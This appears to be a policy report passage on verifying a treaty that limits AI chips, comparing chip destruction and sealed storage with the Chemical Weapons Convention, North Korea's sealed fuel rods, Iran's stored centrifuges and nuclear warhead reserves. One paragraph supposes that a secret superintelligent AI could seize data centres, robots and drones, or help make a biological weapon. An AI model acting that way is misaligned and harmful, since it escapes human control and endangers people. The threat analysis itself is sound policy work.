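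A site of that size would also be hard to hide. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calculates that running 10,000 advanced chips on diesel generators would take about one tank truck of fuel a day, so 100,000 would take about ten. Ordinary power lines are usually visible, and burying them takes conspicuous construction. If there were no other large AI data centres, there would be fewer innocent explanations for a building that used this much electricity and gave off this much heat. The commenter puts the chance that spies would discover such a project at more than 70 percent, and expects that other countries would then bomb it. That leaves a chance of up to 30 percent that spies never find it, which is high if the project could produce superintelligence.

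The commenter thinks neither the United States nor China would start one, since governments that had destroyed their own chipmaking machines would have to be genuinely afraid of AI. Another participant objected that each country could still gain power by building AI somewhat more capable than the treaty allowed, so very frightened governments would agree on a lower limit and then have the same reason to exceed it. The commenter answered that countries sometimes keep their promises even when breaking them would benefit them. Some do, but a treaty with this much at stake can't rely on that alone.

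Dismantling may also leave less for a hidden project to seize. Under Plan A, a secret AI smarter than any other could try to take over a few percent of the world's enormous data centres, along with the robots and drones that a growing economy had already built. Without those, it would have to build its own industry first, and other countries would probably see the construction. The commenter therefore considers Plan A more vulnerable than dismantling. The argument is persuasive unless the AI could do great damage without much industry, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

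How much hidden chips matter depends largely on how many declared chips the parties keep. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents and destroyed 90 percent of them, the declared stock would still be 20 times as large as that of a hidden project with 100,000. After a 99 percent cut, it would be only twice as large. A smaller cut leaves law-abiding countries more chips with which to respond to a hidden project, but it also leaves more chips that someone could divert or use for banned training.

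The participants disagreed about what the extra years would be good for, even if no one hid anything. One objected that a long shutdown brings much less benefit than Plan A if nobody uses AI for useful work in the meantime. The commenter who favoured dismantling thought the world might become more peaceful and democratic over a century, as Europe has since 1926, and would then handle AI better.

### Destruction as a reserve measure

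MIRI shares the fear of superintelligence behind these proposals, but it doesn't recommend destroying chips at the start. Its treaty commentary at If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies describes gathering chips in monitored facilities as the only feasible option at present "short of physically destroying all existing stockpiles". The chips lack the security features inspectors would need to monitor them remotely. According to the commentary, developing these features could take two to five years, and retrofitting chips whose location is already known might take another one or two.

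Keeping the chips shortens breakout time. Scher and colleagues present keeping them as a compromise between safety and what governments might accept, and admit they may not have struck the best balance.

The commentary also mentions destruction as a possible later step. Once a country's chips are in a few known places, the other parties can destroy them more easily if it keeps violating the treaty. That threat is useful only if they can destroy the chips before the country finishes a banned training run. With a million chips already running, the example run takes about two weeks.

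## How long agreed destruction took under the Chemical Weapons Convention

After governments agree to destroy something, the work can take much longer than they planned. The fullest record comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997. It bans chemical weapons and requires its members, 193 countries by 2023, to destroy any they have. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check that they do. The treaty allowed ten years for this, but members took 26 years to destroy the last declared stocks.

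### What the treaty requires

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines destruction as converting chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way to a form unsuitable for production of chemical weapons", and it requires that shells, bombs and other devices be made permanently unusable. A country can choose its own method, but it can't dump the weapons in water, bury them or burn them in open pits, and it has to do the work in plants designed for the purpose. A country with a large stock therefore had to build several industrial plants before it could destroy much.

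The most detailed timetable covers Category 1, the weapons based on chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, VX and mustard agent. Each country had to destroy at least 1 percent of these by April 2000, 20 percent by April 2002, 45 percent by April 2004 and the rest by April 2007. Countries had to destroy weapons based on other chemicals, as well as empty munitions, in equal yearly steps by April 2002.

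The Convention deliberately made destruction start slowly, and its text cites undiminished security, early confidence-building and the gradual gaining of experience as reasons for the order of destruction. In the first three years, a country mainly had to show that one plant worked. Requiring equal percentages also shrinks the gap in tonnes between a larger stock and a smaller one. Russia had about 12,000 tonnes more than the United States, and if both had destroyed 45 percent, the gap would have been about 6,600 tonnes.

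A country that couldn't finish by 2007 could ask the other members for more time by submitting an explanation and a detailed plan. The members could extend the deadline by up to five years, to April 2012 at the latest. A country that received an extension had to report its progress every 90 days.

### The exception for factories

Fourteen countries declared 97 plants that had made chemical weapons or filled munitions with them. The owner normally had to demolish the buildings and all the equipment. Until then, the owner had to disconnect the production equipment, block the pipes and cut the road and rail links for heavy transport. Inspectors fitted seals and could visit each plant up to four times a year.

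A country could instead ask to convert a plant to peaceful use. OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, the relevant part of the treaty text, requires the owner to destroy all specialised equipment, remove any features that distinguish the building from an ordinary chemical plant, and explain how it will prevent the plant from becoming a standby weapons factory. The converted plant may not handle the most tightly controlled chemicals. For ten years, inspectors can enter at any time, look at everything and take samples. After that, the OPCW's Executive Council decides what further checks to make.

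By the end of 2018, the owners had destroyed 74 of the 97 plants and converted the other 23, according to the United Nations. Seven of the converted plants were still being monitored when NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, reported on them.

The treaty also has a rule about breakout time, although it doesn't use the term. A country could temporarily turn a weapons factory into a plant for destroying weapons only if restarting weapons production there would take at least as long as at a factory that was closed and under maintenance. A chip agreement could use a similar test for any site that keeps running, but it would be harder to apply because the same H100s can serve customers or train a banned model, while a nerve-agent plant has specialised equipment that inspectors can identify and destroy.

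### Why the United States took until 2023

The world's declared stocks came to 72,304 tonnes. Russia had 39,967 tonnes. The United States had about 28,000, judging by what was left when only American weapons remained.

The American programme began in 1985, twelve years before the treaty took effect. The Army expected to finish by 1994 for $1.7 billion. Audits by GAO, which checks federal spending for Congress, show how that estimate changed. The last row of the table comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Disposal of Chemical Arms in U.S. Lags as Costs Mount*.

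| Year | Estimated cost | State of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $1.7 billion | Completion planned for 1994 |
| 1990 | Over $3.4 billion | Set to miss a legal deadline of 1997 |
| 1991 | $6.5 billion | Completion date slipping again |
| 1995 | $11.9 billion | 2 percent destroyed, completion planned for 2004 |
| 2000 | $14.9 billion | Last 10 percent expected to miss the treaty deadline |
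| 2001 | $24 billion | Over 23 percent destroyed, no method chosen at two sites |

The estimate grew 14-fold in 16 years. General inflation explains little of this, since American consumer prices rose by only about two thirds in that time. Work continued for another 22 years after the $24 billion estimate, so the final cost may well have been higher.

The Army planned to destroy the weapons where it stored them, which avoided hauling nerve agent across the country but required a plant at each of nine sites. Every plant needed permits, and people nearby could object. According to GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (1990), the Army said it had fallen behind because of stricter environmental requirements for incinerators, budget cuts and delays in operating the plants. GAO's *Chemical Weapons Disposal* (1995) reported that the Army had built only two of the nine incinerators, and only the one on Johnston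 Atoll in the Pacific was working. The programme had spent about $2 billion.

Many people living near the sites feared that incinerators would release poison. In 1997, GAO found that people generally agreed the weapons had to be destroyed, but the Defense Department and the affected states and localities had not agreed on how. Looking for alternatives to incineration took more time. By 2000, two states had rejected incineration, and GAO expected that the tenth of the stockpile stored there would not be destroyed by the 2007 deadline.

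In 2001 the United States was ahead of the treaty's timetable. It had destroyed over 23 percent of its stockpile, and the next stage required 20 percent by April 2002. The last part of the stockpile caused the longest delay. In September 2019, more than twelve years after the original deadline, 6.95 percent of the most dangerous American weapons remained. Workers destroyed the last American weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, at Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. The OPCW (2023) confirmed the same day that all the world's declared stocks had been destroyed.

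### Why Russia took until 2017

Russia had the largest stock of chemical weapons, and its economy was in crisis in the 1990s. It adopted a destruction programme in 1996 but did not open its first plant, at Gorny near Saratov, until 2002, according to Interfax's *Russia completes scrapping chemical weapons*. Under the convention, it should have destroyed a fifth of its most dangerous weapons by then.

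Foreign governments paid for part of Russia's early destruction work. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2006) describes how Congress, from 1992, authorised more than $1 billion to help Russia build a plant at Shchuch'ye to destroy about 14 percent of its stockpile. Russia later paid for most of the work itself as its economy recovered. It used seven plants, and the last, at Kizner, finished on 27 September 2017.

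A Russian minister put his country's spending at more than 290 billion roubles, or over $5 billion, according to The Herald's *Russia reports destruction of all remaining chemical weapons*. That is about $125,000 a tonne. The 2001 American estimate comes to about $860,000 a tonne, nearly seven times as much. The comparison is rough, because wages and exchange rates differ and the Russian figure may leave out foreign aid, but spending more per tonne didn't make the United States destroy its weapons faster.

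### Guarding the weapons during the wait

Destruction took so long that the treaty also had to govern storage. Once a country declared its weapons, it could move them out of storage only to destroy them. It could do routine maintenance, but it couldn't replace the chemical agent or the munition bodies, since that would have let it renew the arsenal while claiming to dismantle it.

Inspectors first counted the weapons, using seals to show whether anyone removed some during the count. They then monitored the sites with both visits and on-site instruments. Their choice of which storage site to visit was unpredictable, and they normally gave 48 hours' notice. At a site they could go anywhere, open any container and tag individual munitions for sampling. The tags showed any attempt to remove the tags themselves.

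The checks became more intensive when destruction began. The Convention's text, reproduced in FAS's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons and Its Verification Pursuant to Article IV*, requires the owner to give at least four hours' written notice before each shipment leaves storage. Inspectors then confirm what arrives, follow it through the plant, and check both the chemical end-product and the mangled metal. They have access to the plant for as long as it is destroying weapons. NACWC counts 2,053 OPCW inspections in all.

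These checks help to explain why the treaty survived two missed deadlines. Under the treaty, a deadline could "in no case" go beyond 15 years, so Russia and the United States could get no further extension after April 2012. Other members could have treated the delay as a reason to stop complying, but they could see that the remaining weapons were in storage and that the quantity kept falling. In practice the deadline moved, and Arms Control Today's *Russia Destroys Last Chemical Weapons* (2017) gives the new American date as 2023. The United States had committed to finish by 30 September of that year and finished twelve weeks early.

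The two largest owners were both late, which probably also helped, because neither was disarming while the other kept everything. Neither seemed to want the weapons back. GAO called the American stockpile obsolete as early as 1990. If inspectors had lost access, or if one side had begun to replace old agent with new, the same delay would have looked much more like cheating.

### What Syria left out

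All these checks start from a country's own list of what it has. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 to avoid airstrikes after a chemical attack near Damascus. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 26 sites, and an international operation destroyed the chemicals. But inspectors kept finding gaps and contradictions in the declaration, and from 2014 on, the OPCW could never confirm that it was complete. The confirmation of July 2023 therefore covered only the stocks that countries had declared.

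Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. They visited 23 sites during 2025, according to Syria's delegate in the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. Syria apparently should have declared at least two locations, and information suggested that more than 100 others might have been involved in the programme.

In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets in Syria (Associated Press, *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). Some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 attack (UN News, *Syria*). In June, the government corrected the declaration it had inherited, adding a production plant, two storage sites and munitions. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first in Syria since 2014.

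The search was still going on at the end of the year. In early November, a team identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons, the OPCW's director-general said in Asharq Al-Awsat's report on the organisation's annual conference (2026). Syria has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, but its foreign minister said that landmines, and records hidden or destroyed under Assad, were slowing the work (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*).

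The inspectors' suspicions were right, but proving it took about twelve years and the fall of a government. An agreement on chips couldn't depend on either the United States or China changing its government and opening its files. Inspectors who verify that the declared stock was destroyed still learn little about what the owner left off the list, and the same problem applies to uncounted chips.

### How well the comparison fits chips

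Most of what delayed the Americans wouldn't apply to chips, because they contain no nerve agent and a country wouldn't have to build nine incinerators before destroying them. Suppose a country has to destroy a million H100s, installed eight to a server. If a technician takes half an hour to remove each of the 125,000 servers and pull out its chips, 200 technicians working eight-hour days need 39 days. If an inspector takes a minute to check each serial number and watch the chip go into a shredder, 50 inspectors need about 42 days. The two jobs can overlap. Even if these guesses are three times too low, the work would take about four months.

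A chip agreement would also need to move much faster than the Convention. If the country followed the Convention's timetable, it could still have 550,000 chips after seven years, enough to complete the example run in 26 days instead of 14.5. After ten years, many of the chips would have failed or become obsolete anyway. The stages could last weeks instead of years, starting with a small one that lets each side confirm the other is destroying its chips. Most of the gain in breakout time would still come at the end, so it would be serious if a country stalled with even a tenth of its chips left.

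Chips are valuable, so their owners would have a reason to resist destruction that owners of chemical weapons hardly had. Old nerve agent cost money to store and earned nothing, so its owners had a reason to get rid of it, and Americans argued mainly about how to destroy it. A million H100s would cost about $31 billion at the 2025 price, and companies would argue about whether to destroy them at all. They could dispute compensation, challenge the order in court or ask for extensions, and earn money from the chips in the meantime. Destruction might therefore take a long time to start, even if the work itself went quickly.

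The Convention has also covered some materials with civilian uses. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that the Convention counts any chemical intended for use as a weapon as a chemical weapon, whether or not it is on the control lists. The treaty required Russia to destroy its stock of phosgene, a poison gas that factories also use to make plastics, but didn't ban the chemical from industry. Phosgene is a closer match for chips than sarin is, but weapons outside the most dangerous category made up only a small part of the world's declared stock, 1,811 tonnes. The record therefore comes overwhelmingly from materials that nobody needed for anything else.

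Chips may also be easier to hide than the Syrian programme was. Chemical inspectors can test a building for breakdown products of a nerve agent long after the agent has gone. A rack of H100s leaves no such residue when removed, but a hidden data centre needs a lot of electricity once it is running.

The Convention's freeze on moving weapons would not be enough for chips, because a chip can do banned work without leaving its rack. An agreement could also require owners to switch off their chips on the day they declare them and keep them in sealed storage until they are shredded, so that owners can't use them to train models or profit from delay.

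## Sealed storage, and what happened to sealed nuclear equipment

Governments could also keep surplus chips switched off and under seal for as long as an agreement lasts. Nobody would have to destroy expensive hardware, and the owners could have it back if the agreement ended. But a government could take the chips back without permission, as North Korea did with sealed nuclear fuel in 2002. Iran later reinstalled some of the centrifuges it had stored under its 2015 nuclear deal.

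### How chips would be stored

Storage would start with counting the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors visiting data centres to do this and to install cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips don't leave. These steps need no new technology, so they could begin as soon as governments let the inspectors in.

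The owner would then shut down the servers and disconnect their power and network cables. The servers could stay in their racks or go into crates. Inspectors would compare the serial numbers with the register, seal the racks, crates or whole rooms, and point cameras at the entrances. They would return later to check the seals, preferably unannounced.

Without seals, inspectors would have to keep examining the chips, because an owner could swap some for broken ones or convincing fakes. Suppose a country stores a million H100s in 125,000 servers and replaces 125 of the servers, which hold 1,000 chips, with dummies. Inspectors would have to open and test about 3,000 randomly chosen servers to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one dummy. If the servers are stored in sealed crates of 20, inspectors can check the 6,250 seals instead.

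A common seal is a loop of fibre-optic cable that runs through a latch. When an inspector closes the seal, a blade inside cuts some of the fibres at random, so light shining through the cable makes a pattern that is very hard to copy. The inspector photographs the pattern and compares the photograph with the seal on the next visit.

Anyone with a pair of cutters can open such a seal in seconds. The seal can't keep people out, and inspectors can tell that someone has had access only when they check it. Monthly visits would be too infrequent for chips, because a country with a million chips sealed in their racks might complete the example training run in three to six weeks. A storage agreement would need inspectors who live near the site, or seals and cameras that report continuously.

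Such monitoring has a good record for things a country has declared. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear inspection systems. An earlier system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly failed to find secret ones, and sealed storage would have the same limitation.

### Why a switched-off chip is easier to check

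Inspectors have to work out what a running chip is doing, and Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult if a government is trying to deceive the inspectors. Power measurements may not distinguish banned training from permitted work, and rerunning some of the work requires a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets. If a chip is in storage, inspectors only have to confirm that it is still there and still off. They don't need to see code, model weights or customer data, so the owner has fewer reasons to refuse inspections.

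Electricity use is also much easier to interpret in a storage hall than in a working data centre. A thousand H100s at full load draw about 700 kilowatts, before cooling. An ordinary meter would show this at once in a hall that should need power only for lights and cameras. In a data centre with 100,000 busy chips, the same thousand would add about 1 percent to the load, which could easily pass for normal variation.

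*The Closing Window* nevertheless treats switching chips off as a last resort, for cases where states don't trust the monitoring of running chips. Even if nobody has fooled the monitors, the agreement may stop working if a rival thinks it likely enough that someone has. Governments could first give each other full access to information about what the chips run. If that wasn't enough, they could switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm that they were off. This would make restraint much more expensive, because governments would lose all the income and services the chips provided, and the stored chips would go out of date.

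### In the racks or in a warehouse

The cheapest way to store chips is to leave them where they are. Nobody has to move delicate equipment or track it in transit. Because the power supply, cooling and network are all in place, the owner can restart work quickly if the agreement ends, but so can a cheater. By the earlier estimate, a country would need one to four weeks to get chips ready for training if they were sealed in their racks, and one to four months if they were in a warehouse.

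Sealed racks are hardest to check when other chips in the same building are still running. Staff have good reasons to be near the sealed racks, and the building's electricity meter can't show whether the stored chips are off. Inspectors would need a meter on each sealed rack or a wall between the stored chips and the running ones.

Chips stored in a warehouse without a large grid connection would be useless until someone moved them. Trucks would have to collect thousands of servers, and cameras and satellites could see them doing it. The country would also need an empty data centre to put the servers in.

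A cheaper option is to leave the chips in their racks and store the network switches and cables elsewhere. Without them, the servers could not exchange data quickly enough for a large training run. But networking equipment is easier to replace than accelerators, so a country planning to cheat could buy a second set in advance.

The parties could also store the chips abroad. The owner would then gain nothing by cutting a seal unless the host country let the chips leave. But the host might keep them, and the United States and China would find it hard to name a country that both trusted with hundreds of thousands of chips.

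### North Korea's fuel rods

North Korea agreed to send its sealed nuclear fuel abroad, but the fuel never left. In October 1994, the country signed the Agreed Framework with the United States, in which it agreed to stop its small reactor at Yongbyon and close its reprocessing plant, which could separate plutonium from used fuel. In return, an American-led consortium would build it two power reactors and supply heavy fuel oil until they were ready.

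About 8,000 used fuel rods were already out of the reactor. They weighed 50,000 kilograms and contained about 25 kilograms of plutonium, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1997). The Congressional Research Service (2004) reported that this was enough plutonium for five or six weapons.

The rods were in a pool, and their metal casing corrodes in water, so American technicians had to pack them into sealed cans. The pool was murky with algae, and when a team arrived in September 1995 it had up to six inches of corroded sludge on the bottom. Cleaning it took five months, although the US Department of Energy had expected about four weeks. Canning began in April 1996, and three quarters of the rods were in cans a year later. By then the department had received $25.8 million for a job it had estimated at $10.2 million, and it expected to need another $5 million a year for upkeep.

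The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, kept inspectors at Yongbyon the whole time. Keeping them there cost the agency about $5 million in 1995 and $6.7 million in 1996.

The rods were supposed to leave North Korea once key parts for the first new reactor arrived. In 1997, GAO expected that to happen within four to seven years. But the reactor project ran late, and by 2002 the parts were not due until mid-2005, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

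In October 2002, the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium. The consortium then suspended the oil deliveries. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) records what followed in December. The last row of the table is North Korea's own account, taken from Hecker's *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Facilities in North Korea* (2004).

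| Date | What North Korea did |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2002 | Announced that it would restart its nuclear sites and asked the IAEA to remove the seals and cameras |
| 21 December | Cut most of the seals at the reactor and disabled equipment there |
| 22 December | Cut all the seals at the pool with the 8,000 rods and disabled the cameras |
| 23 and 24 December | Broke the seals at the fuel factory and the reprocessing plant |
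| 27 December | Told the IAEA that its inspectors had to leave, which they did on 31 December |
| Mid-January to end of June 2003 | Separated the plutonium from the rods |

The seals and cameras worked as intended. Inspectors at the site reported the first broken seals on 21 December, nine days after North Korea announced its plans. If North Korea's account is accurate, it then needed about six months to get all the plutonium out.

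Other governments mostly spent that time talking. The Los Angeles Times' *North Korea Ratchets Up Its Nuclear Efforts* (2002) described rebukes and a weekend of diplomacy after North Korea cut the seals. The IAEA's board passed a resolution on 6 January and referred the matter to the UN Security Council on 12 February. On 9 April, the Council expressed "concern". American, Chinese and North Korean officials met in Beijing later that month, when the reprocessing was probably well under way. President Clinton had considered bombing Yongbyon during the crisis of 1993 and 1994, but an attack could have started a war in which North Korean artillery hit Seoul.

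Once the inspectors had gone, nobody outside North Korea could be sure what was happening to the rods. The Nautilus Institute's *Getting Back to Go* (January 2003) noted that trucks might be taking them away. In April, North Korean officials claimed they had finished reprocessing, which few people believed. In January 2004, they showed an empty pool to an unofficial American delegation that included Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. He concluded that they had most likely extracted 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, but he couldn't confirm that the metal they showed him was plutonium or that it came from those rods.

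North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions five days later. In July 2007, after a new deal, inspectors returned and sealed the site again. In September 2008, North Korea had the inspectors remove the seals from the reprocessing plant, and they left the following April.

A country that broke the seals on a chip store could use the contents much sooner than in the nuclear case, because chips need no slow chemical treatment first. Other governments would have three to six weeks to act instead of six months, so they would have to agree on their response before anyone broke a seal.

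### Iran's stored centrifuges

The 2015 deal lengthened Iran's breakout time partly by putting centrifuges in storage. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to increase the share of U-235, the isotope that bombs need. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, according to a summary from Senator Manchin's office. It could use 5,060 of these to enrich uranium at Natanz. The other 1,044 stayed at Fordow, an underground site where Iran agreed not to enrich uranium for 15 years.

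Iran removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and put them under continuous IAEA monitoring, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* reports that about 2,000 of them were moved from Fordow to Natanz for storage. Most of the removed centrifuges were IR-1s, Iran's oldest and least productive model, but about 1,000 were newer IR-2ms. Iran also dismantled the pipes connecting the centrifuges, and inspectors monitored those too. The deal let Iran take IR-1s out of storage to replace broken ones.

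In May 2018, President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal and brought back sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them in stages, announcing each one. In November 2019, it took days to restart uranium enrichment at Fordow, using centrifuges that had stayed in place. Chips left in their racks would similarly let a country resume using them quickly.

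At Natanz, Iran reinstalled some of the newer machines from storage. By late 2022, it also had 36 groups of IR-1s there, six more than the deal allowed. Six groups contain about 1,000 centrifuges, so most of the stored IR-1s probably never added to Iran's capacity. The larger increase came from thousands of newly built machines, each of which can do several times the work of an IR-1.

Inspectors lost track of this new production before they lost access to the enrichment plants. In February 2021, Iran began withholding footage from the cameras installed under the deal, including those in workshops that made centrifuge parts. In June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticised it, Iran removed 27 cameras. Inspectors still visited Natanz and Fordow, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had built or where it kept them all. The same gap would arise with chips if inspectors guarded a warehouse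 carefully but nobody monitored the factory making new chips.

Other countries had five and a half years of warning between the restart at Fordow and the first Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Governments spent most of that time on negotiations, sanctions and resolutions. They could hardly enforce the original deal, since the United States had left it first.

### What inspectors knew after June 2025

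On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board declared that Iran was violating its inspection agreement, because it had failed for years to explain undeclared nuclear material. Israel attacked Iran the next day and continued until 24 June, and the United States bombed three sites on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for their safety. According to the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian, Iran's president signed a law on 2 July suspending cooperation, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo in September on how inspections could resume, and Iran declared that agreement void on 20 November.

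A second war began on 28 February 2026 and damaged more nuclear sites. In September, inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant but could not get into the other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). The same month, the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

Inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day before the attacks of June 2025. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reported that in November 2026 they could not locate 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. Iran had enriched the 440.9 kilograms to 60 percent, and weapons typically need about 90 percent. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that the 440.9-kilogram figure is an estimate for 13 June 2025, so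 it may not match what Iran has now. It adds that the lack of verification does not prove that Iran has diverted any uranium.

The IAEA calls this a loss of continuity of knowledge. Inspectors know what was in a place when they last checked, and seals and cameras let them assume that nothing has changed since. After a long enough gap in monitoring, they can no longer assume this and have to count everything again. If the owner has moved the items or bombs have buried them, the new count may never match the old one.

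Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. They have never been inside and still don't know exactly where it is, according to Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*. Natanz is among the bombed sites that Iran has closed to inspectors, so they can't check how many of the stored centrifuges survived or whether Iran has moved them.

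Bombing a store of sealed chips could cause the same problem. Suppose an attack destroyed 80 percent of a million H100s and the inspectors then had to leave. The owner could move the remaining 200,000 to a secret site and complete the example run there in about 73 days. The attacker would have gained time, but would no longer know where the chips were.

### Would destruction have changed the outcome?

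Getting rid of North Korea's fuel rods would probably have delayed its nuclear programme by a few years. The rods contained 25 kilograms of plutonium, and the country's reactor, if restarted, would have taken about four years to replace it at about 6 kilograms a year. North Korea may also have had enough plutonium from before 1994 for one or two weapons. A British company told GAO that taking the rods abroad, reprocessing them and storing the products for up to five years would cost $50 million to $100 million.

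Removing the rods would not have stopped North Korea from enriching uranium. In January 2004, a vice minister told Hecker's delegation that his country had no enrichment programme or equipment. Financial News (2026) reports that in June 2026 North Korea published photographs of a new enrichment plant, which the IAEA identified as the second at Yongbyon, and that the agency thinks the country's capacity is still growing. BusinessWorld's *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity* (2026) reports that Grossi, the IAEA's director general, warned in April of "very serious" advances in the country's ability to make nuclear weapons.

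In Iran, destroying the stored centrifuges would have made even less difference. If a newer machine does five times the work of an IR-1, about 2,600 newer machines can replace 13,000 stored IR-1s, and Iran built more than 2,600. Destruction would have denied Iran some spares and perhaps slowed the first stages of its expansion. Preventing the expansion would also have required the other countries to keep control of the workshops.

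The history of Iran's uranium supports this. The deal required Iran to get rid of 98 percent of its enriched uranium, leaving about 300 kilograms, and Iran shipped most of the surplus abroad. Shipping it abroad was much harder to undo than sealing it in Iran would have been. But Iran still had working centrifuges, and by June 2025 it had built its stockpile back up to about 9,000 kilograms, some of it far more enriched than before.

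The deal also required Iran to remove and destroy the core of its reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium for weapons. Iran still had no reactor operating there when Israel bombed the site in June 2025. Destroying the core kept Iran from producing plutonium at Arak for more than nine years, although Iran had less need for plutonium while it could enrich uranium.

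## Irreversibility and reserve stockpiles in nuclear disarmament

Iran could bring back its stored centrifuges far more easily than its destroyed reactor core. The United States and Russia have both endorsed irreversibility as a principle of disarmament, yet each has kept a large reserve of warheads that it withdrew from service and could put back.

### A matter of degree

The principle of irreversibility goes back to arms-control talks between Washington and Moscow in the 1990s. In 2000, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which nearly every country has joined, agreed on 13 steps towards disarmament. The fifth was that irreversibility should "apply to nuclear disarmament, nuclear and other related arms control and reduction measures" (Mayhew, 2025). In 2010, the members committed to applying it together with verifiability and transparency, according to *The Balance of Confidence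 and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (2025), a study from VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna.

The members never agreed on what "irreversibility" means, and a working paper that the United Nations published for a later conference found no common definition. Taken literally, irreversible disarmament is impossible, because nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build a bomb. VCDNP points out that a country could always start again if it had enough time and money and was willing to endure the international reaction. In 2011, VERTIC, a London organisation that studies treaty verification, proposed a more useful definition, "the costs and difficulty of reversal" (quoted in a Wilton Park conference paper, 2023).

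On that definition, one disarmament step can be more irreversible than another, and breakout time is one way to measure the difference. An easily reversed step can also last for decades because no government wants to undo it, but Wilton Park warns that governments' priorities and fears can change suddenly.

### What the treaties removed and what they left

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was the last treaty to limit their long-range nuclear forces. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also capped launchers (missile silos, submarine missile tubes and bombers) at 800, including those not in use. The cap on unused launchers was meant to keep either country from "breaking out" of the treaty quickly, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

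The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *United States of America* notes that New START limited how many warheads each country could deploy but not how many it could possess. A warhead stopped counting toward the limit once technicians took it off its missile and put it in a bunker.

Earlier treaties had not required countries to destroy warheads either. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States destroyed its ground-launched cruise missiles by 1991 but could keep their warheads. It finished dismantling the warheads more than thirty years later. Dismantling all 400 took about 15 years, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*. In 1997, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that their next treaty should include destroying warheads, but the two countries never concluded that treaty.

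Negotiators concentrated on launchers partly because satellites can photograph silos, submarines and bomber bases. A warhead is small, its design is secret, and it can be stored in a bunker with hundreds of others. Even verifying launchers under New START took 328 inspections and 25,017 notifications before Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

The treaties did lead to the destruction of some hardware. In 2024, the United States eliminated six Minuteman III missiles and the first stages of eight Trident II missiles, some by firing them in tests, according to the US State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025).

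The next table shows what each country had in early 2026. The Russian figures come from *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

| Warheads (estimates) | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 1,770 | 1,796 |
| In storage, for long-range forces | 1,930, including some shorter-range bombs | 810 |
| In storage, for shorter-range forces | Included above | 1,794 |
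| Retired but largely intact | 1,342 | 1,020 |
| Total | 5,042 | 5,420 |

Both deployed figures are above the treaty's limit of 1,550, partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, while these estimates include all the weapons at bomber bases. The American figure also includes 100 bombs in Europe that the treaty didn't cover. The Russian figure includes 1,596 warheads on missiles, which alone is slightly above the limit. Kristensen and colleagues cite a State Department judgement that Russia may have exceeded the limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

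In both countries, most warheads are not deployed. Retired warheads can also wait a long time to be dismantled. The United States dismantled more than 1,000 a year on average in the 1990s but only 69 in 2023. At that rate, it would need 19 years to dismantle its retired warheads. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, expect that the world may soon add new warheads faster than it dismantles old ones.

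### The American hedge

The United States calls its stored warheads a hedge. The policy dates from the 1994 Nuclear Posture Review, which planned cuts in American forces but kept the means to rebuild them. Russia was then on fairly good terms with the United States, but the Clinton administration worried that Russia's reforms might fail and a hostile government might take over.

The hedge also protects against technical failure. Minuteman III missiles carry one of two warhead types, the W78 or the W87. If engineers found a serious defect in one type, the Air Force could replace it with the other, provided enough were in storage.

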